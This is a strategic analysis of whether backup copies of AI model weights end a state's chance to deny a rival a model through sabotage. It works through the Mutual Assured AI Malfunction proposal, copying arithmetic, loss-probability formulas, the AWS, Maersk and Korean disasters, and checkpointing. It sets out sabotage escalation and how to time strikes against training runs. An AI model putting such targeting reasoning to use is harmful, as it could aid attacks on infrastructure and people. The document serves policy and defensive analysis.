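# Backup Copies of AI Model Weights and the Closing Window for Denial

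## What model weights are and what it means to deny them to a rival

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it acquires in training. Developers store them as a file, and anyone who has the file, the software that reads it and enough suitable chips can run the model. Files are easy to copy, and this now figures in arguments about war and deterrence between great powers. A state that fears an AI system a rival is building could sabotage the project or bomb the data centers where the work goes on. But if the rival has already finished the model and put copies of the weights in several places, the attack may destroy a lot of equipment and leave the model intact. Some strategists conclude that a state has to act before training ends if it wants to keep such a system out of a rival's hands, because afterwards the copies will survive any attack.

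### Weights, training and inference

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons, with connections from one layer to the next. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. Training consists of adjusting these weights whenever the model makes mistakes (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). A language model starts with random weights and produces gibberish. The training program feeds it a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and shifts the weights very slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this step over billions or trillions of examples. Everything the model learns this way is stored in the weights, and nobody writes its abilities in by hand.

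Training has two main stages. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then shapes the model for use through further training on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. This stage usually needs less computing and more human labour. Along the way, developers save checkpoints, copies of the unfinished weights from which they can resume training if something goes wrong.

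People in the field use "compute" to mean the chips and the power and buildings behind them. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. As of July 2026, the largest training run it knew of, for the model Grok 4, had taken about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

Running a finished model to get work out of it is called inference, and its computing needs differ from those of training. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, while inference takes about two per weight for every token the model handles. By that estimate, training a model on 20 trillion tokens takes as much compute as using it to produce 60 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. A single answer therefore takes very little compute compared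 with the training run, but a large fleet of AI workers running day and night can use a lot. Newer reasoning systems have also increased the compute needed for inference, because they work through a problem at length before answering. A training run normally needs its chips to work together for months, while inference can be split into separate jobs for different machines.

Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights can fit on one ordinary storage drive. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* says that such files can run to terabytes, yet copying them would be trivial for someone with unthrottled access. RAND, the American policy research organisation, calls the weights an AI company's "crown jewels" because they are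 the product of its spending on data, algorithms and compute.

### Denial and punishment

Deterrence means attaching drawbacks to an action so that it looks less attractive. David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates two kinds with the American effort to deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Arming Taiwan with anti-ship missiles is deterrence by denial, because the missiles make a landing more likely to fail. Threatening severe sanctions is deterrence by punishment, because the threat would not physically stop a landing but gives Beijing reason to expect that even a successful conquest would leave China worse off.

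Denial can also mean prevention without a threat. A navy that sinks an invasion fleet in port has denied the invasion, regardless of what the fleet's commanders believed beforehand. Both uses of the word depend on whether the attack would work. A threat to wreck a rival's AI project deters by denial only to the extent that the rival expects to end up without the AI, and backup copies directly affect that expectation. They matter much less to deterrence by punishment, because a state with fifty copies of a model still has ports, power stations and an economy to lose.

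Abecassis, drawing on the deterrence scholar Michael Mazarr, notes that strategists often consider credible denial more stable than punishment and less likely to escalate. This helps explain the appeal of a scheme that relies mainly on denial.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The scheme, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, published in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Under MAIM, rival states deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that looks like one.

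They expect states to fear superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain this fear in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even find a way around nuclear deterrence. Its rivals could not rely on a promise to use the system only for peaceful purposes. The most likely route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the AI research and each generation builds the next. An initial lead of a few months might become impossible to close. The developer might instead lose control of the system and endanger its rivals along with itself, so the rivals have a reason to intervene in either case.

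It is hard to say how many governments think like this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe an American narrative in which a race with China is already under way, and cite a congressional commission that in 2024 recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence. They also cite sceptics, including the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to erase any lead before it matters much.

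Under MAIM, states that fear being overtaken interfere early with a rival's AI project, and each state holds back because it knows its rivals would interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this is preemption, and liken it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Critics had compared it with nuclear retaliation and judged it inadequate. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement that they can verify more easily.

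Sabotage would escalate in stages. It would begin with covert operations that degrade a training run, perhaps without the developer noticing at first. Open cyberattacks would come next, then physical strikes on data centers and their power supply, and finally broader hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI. Abecassis observes that this last stage moves from denial to punishment. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* adds intermediate steps (cutting fibre-optic cables, damaging grid connections and assassinating leading researchers) and extends the list to nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would burn out electronics across a continent. Escalating slowly gives the other side a chance to back down, and it suits an attacker who does not know in advance how much force will be enough.

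All of this assumes that AI projects are easy to disrupt, and Hendrycks and Khoja give several reasons why they might be. Frontier development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax. The supply chain for the best chips is fragile enough that a powerful state could block it for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but only with time and money it would rather spend on staying competitive. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, cite precedents for this sort of interference: Allied sabotage of the German nuclear programme in the Second World War, and cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes.

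MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation, which Delaney treats separately. Delaney gives the forecast a probability of about 25%, counting it as fulfilled if threats and attacks slow AI development by at least six months. The recommendation is that states keep their projects open to sabotage for the sake of stability, and avoid hardening them in ways a rival would see as a drastic escalation. By contrast, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient.

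### The argument from surviving copies

Most of the weaknesses that Hendrycks and Khoja list belong to the machinery that makes a model. Once the model exists as a file, its owner can protect it in a much cheaper way, by copying it. Set out as premises, the argument that this closes off denial runs:

1. Weights are cheap to copy, and their owner will keep enough copies that no plausible attack reaches them all.
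2. One surviving copy restores the capability.
3. To deny a rival the capability, an attacker has to remove it.

Therefore, denial must act before or during training.

If some copy of a model's weights always survives, and any copy is enough to restore the capability, then no attack on a finished model can remove the capability permanently. If denial requires permanent removal, an attack can deny a rival the model only before the finished weights exist. The window for denial is the period in which an attack can still keep a rival from having a given model. On this argument, it closes when training ends, though an attack made before then could also fail.

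The first two premises are factual. The first half of Premise 1 depends on what copying costs and is close to a truism. The second half depends on how many copies particular developers keep and where, and on what particular attackers can find and reach. Premise 2 is about engineering. It assumes that the file is the scarce ingredient, so anyone who still has it can find the chips, power, software and staff to run it again.

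Premise 3 is strategic because it depends on what the attacking state wants. A government that expects its rival to dominate it permanently may accept only the model's disappearance, but one that needs six months to catch up or negotiate might be satisfied if its rival kept the file and could not use it during that time. Under Delaney's six-month test for MAIM, delay already counts as a kind of success. Someone who accepts both factual premises can therefore still reject the conclusion by arguing that a long enough delay is sufficient for denial.

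The conclusion also treats two periods as one, though they may need different answers. Before training, there are no weights to save, and an attacker's targets are chips, chip factories, power supplies and half-built data centers. Abecassis would prefer deterrence at this level, applied to advanced chip fabrication or the concentration of compute, because outsiders can monitor it. During training, developers save checkpoints. If they discover that someone has tampered with a run, they can go back to the last good checkpoint, so something like premise 1 may also hold for an unfinished model.

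It is also unclear how long "during" lasts. Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and that frontier systems will reach this limit around 2027. In 2024, according to Epoch AI, final training runs took only 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on compute for research and development, and the share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers. If an attacker spoils the final run, the developer still has what it learned from the rest of that work.

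Training can also start from an existing model. Barnett and Scher think that large pre-training runs might be relatively easy to sabotage, but that if a dangerous capability needed only a little post-training on an existing model, other states could find it very hard to get early warning or to prevent it. The weights needed for that post-training would already exist, perhaps with backups in several places, before the dangerous training began.

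## How many copies exist and how many would survive an attack

Arithmetic is enough to settle most of premise 1's claim about the cost of copying. Its claim about how many copies owners keep is harder to check, because AI companies do not publish their backup arrangements, and the best evidence on how backups fare in a disaster comes from organisations that were storing something other than model weights.

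### File size and copying time

The size of a weights file is roughly the number of weights (also called parameters) times the number of bytes each one takes up. A trillion parameters at one byte each take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A network link that carries ten gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data center, moves that file in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. Real transfers take somewhat longer because links carry other traffic and the drives at either end can be slower than the link.

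Developers choose how many bytes to use per parameter. Many models come out of training at two bytes per parameter, and developers often round the weights afterwards to one byte or half a byte. This step, called quantization, makes the file smaller but the model a little less accurate. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists both two-byte and one-byte versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The two-byte file takes up 51.8 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte) and the one-byte file takes up 28.8.

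Kimi K3, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, tests the rule at a much larger scale. Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a four-bit format, or half a byte each, which should come to 1.4 terabytes. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes. The extra 11% is unsurprising, because four-bit formats also store scaling factors and some parts of a model usually stay at higher precision. Copying the whole file at ten gigabits a second takes about 21 minutes. The rule works for other formats too. Kimi K3's predecessor, Kimi K2, had a trillion parameters, and Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured it at 958.52 gigabytes, close to one byte per parameter. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), an unrelated open release, has 375 billion parameters and takes up 758 gigabytes,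 about two bytes per parameter.

The leading American developers do not disclose how many parameters their closed models have, so outsiders cannot do the same calculation for them. But the conclusion would hold even if their models were much larger. A model with ten times as many parameters as Kimi K3, stored at two bytes each, would take up 56 terabytes and take about twelve and a half hours to send over the same link. A developer that limits outgoing traffic to hinder thieves would also slow its own backups, but it could still carry the drives out of the building.

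### Where copies already are

A model must be loaded into the memory of the chips that run it, so every server or group of servers that can run the model on its own holds a complete copy. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*, a third-party compressed version of Kimi K3, fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A company with many users may therefore run hundreds or thousands of copies at once. Chip memory loses its contents when the power fails, but operators normally also keep the weights on drives so that they can restart a server.

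Most of these copies are close together. A thousand servers in one building are a single target for an air strike, so the number of separate sites matters more than the number of copies. That number grows as other companies begin to run the model. On the day Kimi K3 came out, Willison found that OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, already offered it from seven providers. Closed models spread through cloud partnerships. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centers, and Amazon and Google do the same for Anthropic's. The weights are presumably stored in many of the regions where customers use them, but no public list shows which.

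The location of one copy of a closed model is unusually well documented. In *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*, OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that three national laboratories share. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) confirmed that o3 was running there on a classified network. Joshua Keating's Vox report, *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026), describes the delivery. In a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, an OpenAI representative arrives with an armed escort, carrying the weights in locked metal briefcases.

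An attacker who destroyed every data center that OpenAI and Microsoft use would miss this copy. Malware that spread through the companies' own systems would have no direct path to it either, although the copy is not strictly offline, because it is on a classified network. But it is held at a nuclear weapons laboratory, which is a likely target in any large war.

Developers also keep models they no longer run. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons included research on past models and the possible welfare of the models themselves, and it called the promise a "small and low-cost first step". Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the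 full retirement process, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* (2026).

Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights implies at least one durable copy of each model, but it does not specify how many copies there are, in how many places, or whether any is offline. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (Zvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*) took it as formalising what he had assumed and hoped the company was already doing. Most outside knowledge on the subject is likewise assumption and hope. It would be surprising if a company spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a file and kept it in one place, but that is an inference from common sense, and one of the cases below shows a government doing something similar.

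Open-weight release is the extreme case. The page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) family on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, has shown about 220,000 downloads of one version, Kimi K2 Thinking. Download counts are a poor measure of lasting copies, because some machines download the same files repeatedly and many people delete them. But if only one download in ten thousand left a lasting copy, there would be about 22 copies in places that nobody has listed. Other people also republish the files. QuantTrio did so in compressed form, and another Hugging Face account hosts Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* itself, though two repositories on one site may well share servers.

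Moonshot could take down its page, but it cannot delete files from other people's drives. A release like this permanently closes the window for denial for that model, and it also gives the would-be attacker the model. The argument about denial therefore concerns closed models, especially those that a developer has finished but not yet released.

Premise 1 also has the least support for these models. Copies accumulate as a model goes into service, reaches cloud partners and government customers, and finally enters an archive. When training ends, the weights may exist on only one campus. By the arithmetic above, the owner could have a second copy in another state or province within the hour, but it might wait because each extra copy is another one to steal. The window for denial would then stay open after training ended, until the first off-site copy arrived, and a frightened rival would have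 the strongest reason to attack just when the owner had the fewest copies.

### The chance of losing every copy

Suppose an owner keeps copies at n sites, and an attack has a chance d of destroying the copy at any one of them. If the outcome at each site is independent of the others, the chance of losing every copy is d multiplied by itself n times:

P(all lost) = dⁿ

The owner loses the model only if the attacker destroys every copy. Suppose a very capable attacker has a 90% chance of destroying the copy at each site (d = 0.9), independently of the others. With three sites, the chance of total loss is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. With fifty, it is 0.5%.

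Independence is a generous assumption, because some events destroy or spoil several copies at once. Malware might spread through the system that manages all the storage. The owner might lose the only key that decrypts the copies, or might have made every copy from a file that was already corrupt. Let c be the chance of a common-cause failure that takes every copy. The total becomes:

P(all lost) = c + (1 − c)dⁿ

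The first term is the chance that the common cause occurs. The second covers the remaining cases, in which the attacker still has to destroy the sites one by one. The table shows the results for d = 0.9 with c at zero and at 5%.

| Sites | Chance of losing all, c = 0 | Chance of losing all, c = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 73% | 74% |
| 10 | 35% | 38% |
| 20 | 12% | 17% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
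| 100 | 0.003% | 5.0% |

With only a few sites, c hardly matters. At fifty sites, it accounts for nearly all the remaining risk, and adding more sites cannot bring the chance of total loss below 5%. Doubling the number of sites from fifty to a hundred cuts that chance from 5.5% to 5.0%, while keeping fifty sites and halving c cuts it to 3.0%.

These values of d and c are illustrations, since nobody has measured either for an attack on model weights. The results depend heavily on d. Bringing the chance of total loss below 1% takes seven independent sites at d = 0.5, 44 at d = 0.9, and 459 at d = 0.99.

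Even without malware or a lost key, the outcomes at different sites are not independent, because they depend on the same attacker, whose skill the owner does not know. Suppose the owner thinks d is equally likely to be 0.81 or 0.99. The average is still 0.9, but the chance of losing all fifty sites rises from 0.5% to about 30%, almost entirely because of the case where d is 0.99. A stolen list of the owner's storage sites would have this effect because it would raise d at every site at once. The 0.5% figure holds only if the owner is fairly sure about d, which few owners could be.

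A site that the attacker may not find improves the odds that a copy survives more than a known site does. An attacker has to find a copy before destroying it with a targeted strike, so d for each site is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of destroying it once found. When sites differ, the chance of losing them all is the product of their separate values of d. With three known sites, each at d = 0.9, that chance is 73%, and a fourth known site lowers it to 66%. If the attacker has only a 30% chance of finding the fourth site, its d is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27, and the chance of total loss falls to 20%. One such site protects the weights as well as about twelve known ones. It is also easy to arrange, because a storage drive in a safe gives off no heat and draws no power, whereas data centers are hard to hide because of their size and heat.

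The attacker does not know n. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that the owner has a site it has missed and will not hit by luck, it cannot be more than 80% confident of destroying every copy, however good its weapons are. Secrecy protects much less against malware, which can reach a machine over a network even if the attacker never learns where the machine is.

### Drones, malware and a battery fire

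Three disasters illustrate these terms. On 1 March 2026, during a war that had begun with American and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit data centers belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud computing provider. Amazon said that drones had "directly struck" two in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

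Each AWS region consists of several availability zones, which are separate data centers with their own power, cooling and networking. Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three zones in the UAE region. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, AWS had designed the system to survive the loss of one zone, but not a coordinated attack on several. The strikes damaged buildings, disrupted power and in places set off fire suppression systems, which caused further water damage.

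The design roughly assumed that zones fail independently. Under that assumption, if each of the three zones has a 1% chance of being lost in a given year, the chance of losing at least two in the same year is about 0.03%. That may be a reasonable estimate for fires and power cuts, but it is useless for an attack, because the attacker can choose to hit several zones together. Copies in separate zones of one region therefore don't count as off-site backups against a drone campaign, even though they do against a fire.

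Copies in other regions were untouched. Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that customers were responsible for their own remote backups, and that AWS told them to restore from these and move their work to Europe, the United States or Asia. AWS repeated the advice at the end of April, with months of repairs still ahead (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). Some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not follow it because data-residency rules required them to keep their data in the country. A small state that insisted on keeping its AI weights at home would be in the same position, whereas the United States or China could keep copies a thousand kilometres apart within its own borders.

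Two zones out of three is not a sound estimate of d. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain facility because it hosted American military work, which suggests they wanted to interrupt a service or send a message. Interrupting a data center is also much easier than destroying the files in it. Amazon referred to "inaccessible" resources, which does not establish how many of the drives in the damaged halls were still readable. An attacker who wanted to eliminate a model would have to destroy the drives themselves and have some way to confirm it.

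The shipping company Maersk had far more copies than Amazon's customers had zones, but nearly lost them all. In June 2017 NotPetya, malware that most experts believe Russia aimed at Ukraine, got into Maersk's network through an office in Odessa. It left computers unable to start and, though it looked like ransomware, offered no real way to recover them. Andrew Powell, who became Maersk's chief information security officer in 2018, said most of the damage happened within seven minutes (Dark Reading, *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms*, 2019).

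Maersk had recent backups of almost all its individual servers but no backups of its domain controllers, which store the map of a network and the rules for who may use what. According to Andy Greenberg's account in WIRED, quoted in *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare* (Bekker, 2018), about 150 domain controllers synchronised their data with one another, so any one of them could in theory replace the rest. Nobody had planned for losing all of them at once. The malware wiped every one it could reach, and a single machine in Ghana survived because a blackout had disconnected it before the attack.

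Accounts differ on where the surviving machine was. Powell placed it in Lagos, and so did Adam Banks, Maersk's security chief at the time of the attack, in Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). The passage of Greenberg's article quoted in Boing Boing's *The true story of Notpetya* (2018) may explain part of the confusion. Greenberg wrote that the Ghana office's connection was so slow that sending several hundred gigabytes to England would have taken days, so an employee flew to Nigeria with the hard drive and handed it to a colleague at the airport, who took it to London. Banks remembered the company's jet collecting the drive from Lagos. All the accounts agree that a power cut saved the machine, and Banks estimated that it shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks.

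With 150 independent sites and d = 0.9, the chance that one or none would survive is about two in a million. Maersk was left with only one copy because its copies were not independent. They ran the same software on the same network and constantly exchanged data, so once the malware got in, they were something like a single site. Almost all of the danger came from c, and the one copy that survived was beyond the reach of the common cause. Banks said that the company's Linux machines, mainframes and storage network also escaped infection, since NotPetya attacked Windows.

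Model weights are easier to protect than a domain controller. Maersk's controllers had to stay connected because their data changed all the time, and an offline copy would have started to go out of date at once. Finished weights do not change, so their owner can disconnect a drive, put it in a vault, and still have the same model five years later. An AI company would therefore have less excuse than Maersk for keeping no offline copy.

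On 26 September 2025, an accidental battery fire broke out at South Korea's National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which runs much of the government's computing. The fire affected 647 systems and destroyed 96, according to Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire*. One of the 96 was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working documents. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup outside the building, so the documents were lost. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that about 191,000 civil servants in 74 agencies were affected.

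This is the n = 1 case of the formula. The chance of a serious fire in any year was presumably small, but with a single site, the chance of losing everything equals the chance of losing that site. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that the other 95 destroyed systems had backups.

An unnamed source said that G-Drive was the exception because it was too large to back up. Tom's Hardware's *South Korean government learns the importance of backups the hard way* called this explanation puzzling, since 858 terabytes is small by data-center standards. At ten gigabits a second, the whole store could have been copied off-site in eight days. It was also about 550 times the size of Kimi K3, so no AI developer could cite size as a reason for not backing up its weights. The organisation in Daejeon had ample means but left a valuable store without a second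 copy because backing it up was inconvenient and nothing had yet gone wrong. Premise 1 assumes that owners will make copies because copying is cheap, and this owner did not.

Even with backups, the systems were slow to return. None of the 96 destroyed systems had a standby server ready to take over, according to Asia Business Daily, and by 4 October only 17.8% of the affected services were running again. *Maintaining infectious disease surveillance during a national IT outage*, by Kwon, Kang and colleagues, reports that the outage in disease reporting lasted until 28 October. Health officials used a telephone hotline and temporary cloud-based forms in the meantime. A year after the fire, the government was still planning the repair. 한 (2026), in *윤호중 행안장관, 국정자원 대전본원 점검…재해복구 체계 구축 속도*, reports a programme to give 97 major systems proper disaster recovery by 2028 and to close the Daejeon center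 in 2030.

### What good practice requires

A common rule for backups, which TechRadar repeats in its report on the fire, is to keep three copies on two kinds of storage, with one off-site. Following this rule would have saved G-Drive but might not have saved Maersk's domain controllers, because malware can reach a copy that is far away and on different equipment.

The first requirement is distance, which depends on the threat. A few kilometres are enough to protect against a fire. In a war, the copies have to be far enough apart that an attacker would need a separate operation for each, and ideally they should have separate air defences and power grids. Recovering from a distant copy takes longer if the link is slow, as the engineers waiting for the drive from Ghana found. A backup site for weights should therefore have either a fast connection that stays physically unplugged until needed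 or a reliable way to move the drives.

At least one copy should be offline. Riviera's *Maersk’s chief information security officer shares how the company changed* quotes the lesson Powell drew from Maersk's experience: "There is no such thing as online backup any more". He meant that state-built malware will destroy anything it can reach, and he said NotPetya specifically attacked online backups. Synchronised copies are especially weak protection because synchronisation also copies deletions and corrupted files. An offline copy is exposed while someone is writing to it, so it helps to have several and never connect them all at once.

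Integrity checks detect corruption that would otherwise go unnoticed. They usually rely on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The owner records the fingerprint when training ends, stores it separately from the weights, and periodically recomputes it for each copy. A match shows that the copy is identical to the original file. If someone had tampered with the model before it was fingerprinted, every copy would pass the check and carry the same flaw, so the owner also needs to test the model's behaviour before making the copies.

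The last requirement is to practise restoring the model. Weights are useless without the software that loads them, the settings that describe the model's structure, and the key if the file is encrypted. Maersk discovered during its recovery that the index to its backups was on an infected server. A proper test starts from the offline copy and a clean machine, without the company's normal network, and finishes when the restored model gives the expected answers to a fixed set of questions. Maersk took nine days to recover its domain controllers, and Powell thought a company should aim for 24 hours.

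Untested copies should count for less in the survival formula. Suppose that one backup in five is unusable, and that each fails independently of the others. At d = 0.9, the chance that a given site leaves the owner with a working copy falls from 10% to 8%. With fifty independent sites, the chance that the owner ends up with no working copy rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. If all the copies need the same key and it has been forgotten, that chance is 100%.

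A well-funded developer could meet all four requirements for a finished model with a handful of drives and a few weeks of one person's work. This is the best reason to believe premise 1, and a rival planning an attack would be rash to assume the developer had not done so.

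## What an attack can destroy while a model is still being trained

Unlike finished weights, the weights of a model in training change every few seconds, so any copy soon falls out of date. An attack on a training run can therefore destroy the progress made since the last copy. That could be ten minutes of training or two months, depending on how the developer saves its work.

### What a checkpoint contains

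At each training step, the chips compute a gradient for every weight, which measures how the model's error would change if that weight increased slightly. A program called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust the weights. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients (m) and of their squares (v), and changes the weight roughly in proportion to m/√v. As a result, a weight changes much faster when its gradients keep the same sign than when they alternate between positive and negative.

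A developer who had saved only the weights could still resume training, but the run would probably lose some progress while the optimizer rebuilt its running averages. Checkpoints therefore include these averages, which makes them much larger than the finished model. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 bytes per parameter: two for the weight as the chips use it, four for a more precise master copy, and four for each of the two running averages. A developer can reduce this to 12 by leaving out the two-byte weights and recreating them from the master copy, while adding the gradients to the full 14 brings the total to about 16. At 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes, seven times as much as the two-byte weights alone.

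A checkpoint also records the run's position in its training data. Meta's engineers save this position after every step so that a run doesn't skip or repeat a batch, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

No single machine holds everything needed to restore the run. Each chip holds a piece of the model and writes it to storage, usually at the same time as the others. The pieces restore the run exactly only if the set is complete and every piece comes from the same training step, so anyone copying checkpoints to another site has to check for both.

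### How often developers save, and where

Developers save copies of a model often during training because large clusters fail frequently. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Data Center Dynamics. Faults in the chips and their memory caused more than half of them. In his notes on large computing systems, Lockwood quotes Meta as saying that it still spent over 90% of the time on useful training.

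Clusters have grown since 2024. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole run takes up to ten minutes at that scale, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Their remedy is to divide the run into 10 to 20 replicas, each with a complete copy of the model. If a chip fails, one replica drops out and catches up later while the others continue, which raises training time to 80%.

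Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* lists three kinds of time lost to a failure: time spent saving checkpoints beforehand, progress lost since the last checkpoint, and time spent getting the system running again. Saving more often reduces the progress lost but takes more time. Meta writes a full checkpoint to storage every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so at most about 33 minutes of work is at risk. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a checkpoint every five to ten minutes for a smaller run on 512 chips.

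Where the checkpoint is stored matters more to an attacker. Han and colleagues use three layers of storage. They save small, frequent updates to the memory of the server doing the work and to the memory of a neighbouring server, which they choose from the same rack because that connection is fast. They save complete checkpoints less often to remote storage, which protects against the loss of a whole rack. "Remote" here means outside the training servers, so the storage may well be in the same building, and a missile that hit the building could destroy all three layers at once.

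Much recent engineering deals with failures that leave the hardware usable. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) improves on a system that keeps checkpoints in memory and a standby server ready. That system recovers a run on 64 chips in 88 seconds, 53 of which it spends redoing lost work. Leto recovers several times faster by leaving the model's working state in place on the surviving chips, but it falls back on ordinary checkpoints if the hardware is beyond use. *Just-in-time* checkpointing, one of the methods that *FailBench* (2026) compares, saves only after a signal that the machine is about to go down. It suits a cloud provider that gives notice before reclaiming its machines, but an attacker is unlikely to give any.

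Meta designed its replicas to cope with broken chips, but they also offer some protection against a strike. A cluster of 100,000 chips spans several neighbouring buildings, and Meta places different replicas in different buildings. An attacker who destroyed one building would leave complete copies of the model in the others, where the run might continue more slowly. But the same attack could easily reach the neighbouring buildings, and they may share a power supply.

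A true off-site checkpoint takes slightly more effort. At ten gigabits a second, a 14-terabyte checkpoint takes about three hours to send. A checkpoint for a model the size of Kimi K3 would be 39 terabytes and take just under nine hours. A developer could therefore send one complete checkpoint a day to a distant site over an ordinary data-center link. It is not publicly known whether the leading developers do this. Each copy they send could also be stolen.

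### How long a strike delays the run

Suppose a strike destroys a developer's cluster 60 days into a 90-day training run. The developer has a day-old checkpoint at another site and a replacement cluster that is four times slower. The checkpoint holds 59 days of progress, so the remaining 31 days of work take 124 days on the replacement cluster. The run finishes on day 184, which is 94 days late. With no off-site checkpoint, the developer has to repeat all 90 days of work, which takes 360 days. The run then finishes on day 420, which is 330 days late.

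The same reasoning works for any strike. If the run was due to take T days, the strike comes on day t, the replacement is k times slower, and the surviving checkpoint is a days old, then:

Delay = (k − 1)(T − t) + k × a

The first term is the delay from doing the remaining work on slower machines, and the second is the delay from redoing lost work. With no off-site checkpoint, a equals t, because everything done so far is lost. The formula assumes that the replacement is ready immediately. Every day the developer spends preparing it adds a day to the delay.

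| Day of the strike | Delay with a day-old off-site checkpoint | Delay with no off-site checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 271 days | 271 days |
| 30 | 184 days | 300 days |
| 60 | 94 days | 330 days |
| 80 | 34 days | 350 days |
| 89 | 7 days | 359 days |
| 90, just before the end | 4 days | 360 days |

If the developer keeps daily checkpoints off-site, the window for denial narrows gradually throughout the training run. Each day the attacker waits shortens the delay from an attack by three days. A strike in the last hour of training delays the developer by four days, and one just after the finished weights have left the site does not delay this model at all.

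If a developer keeps no off-site checkpoints, an attacker gains by waiting, because there is more work to destroy. The delay an attack causes rises to 360 days at the end of the run, then falls to zero once a copy of the finished weights is safely elsewhere. The claim that the window closes when training ends is fairly accurate for this developer, but it greatly overstates an attacker's opportunity against a rival that keeps off-site checkpoints.

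The more delay an attacker needs, the sooner the window closes. In this single run, with daily off-site checkpoints, an attacker would have to strike by about day 30 to meet Delaney's six-month test, when two thirds of the training remains. An attacker who needs only a month's delay could wait until about day 80.

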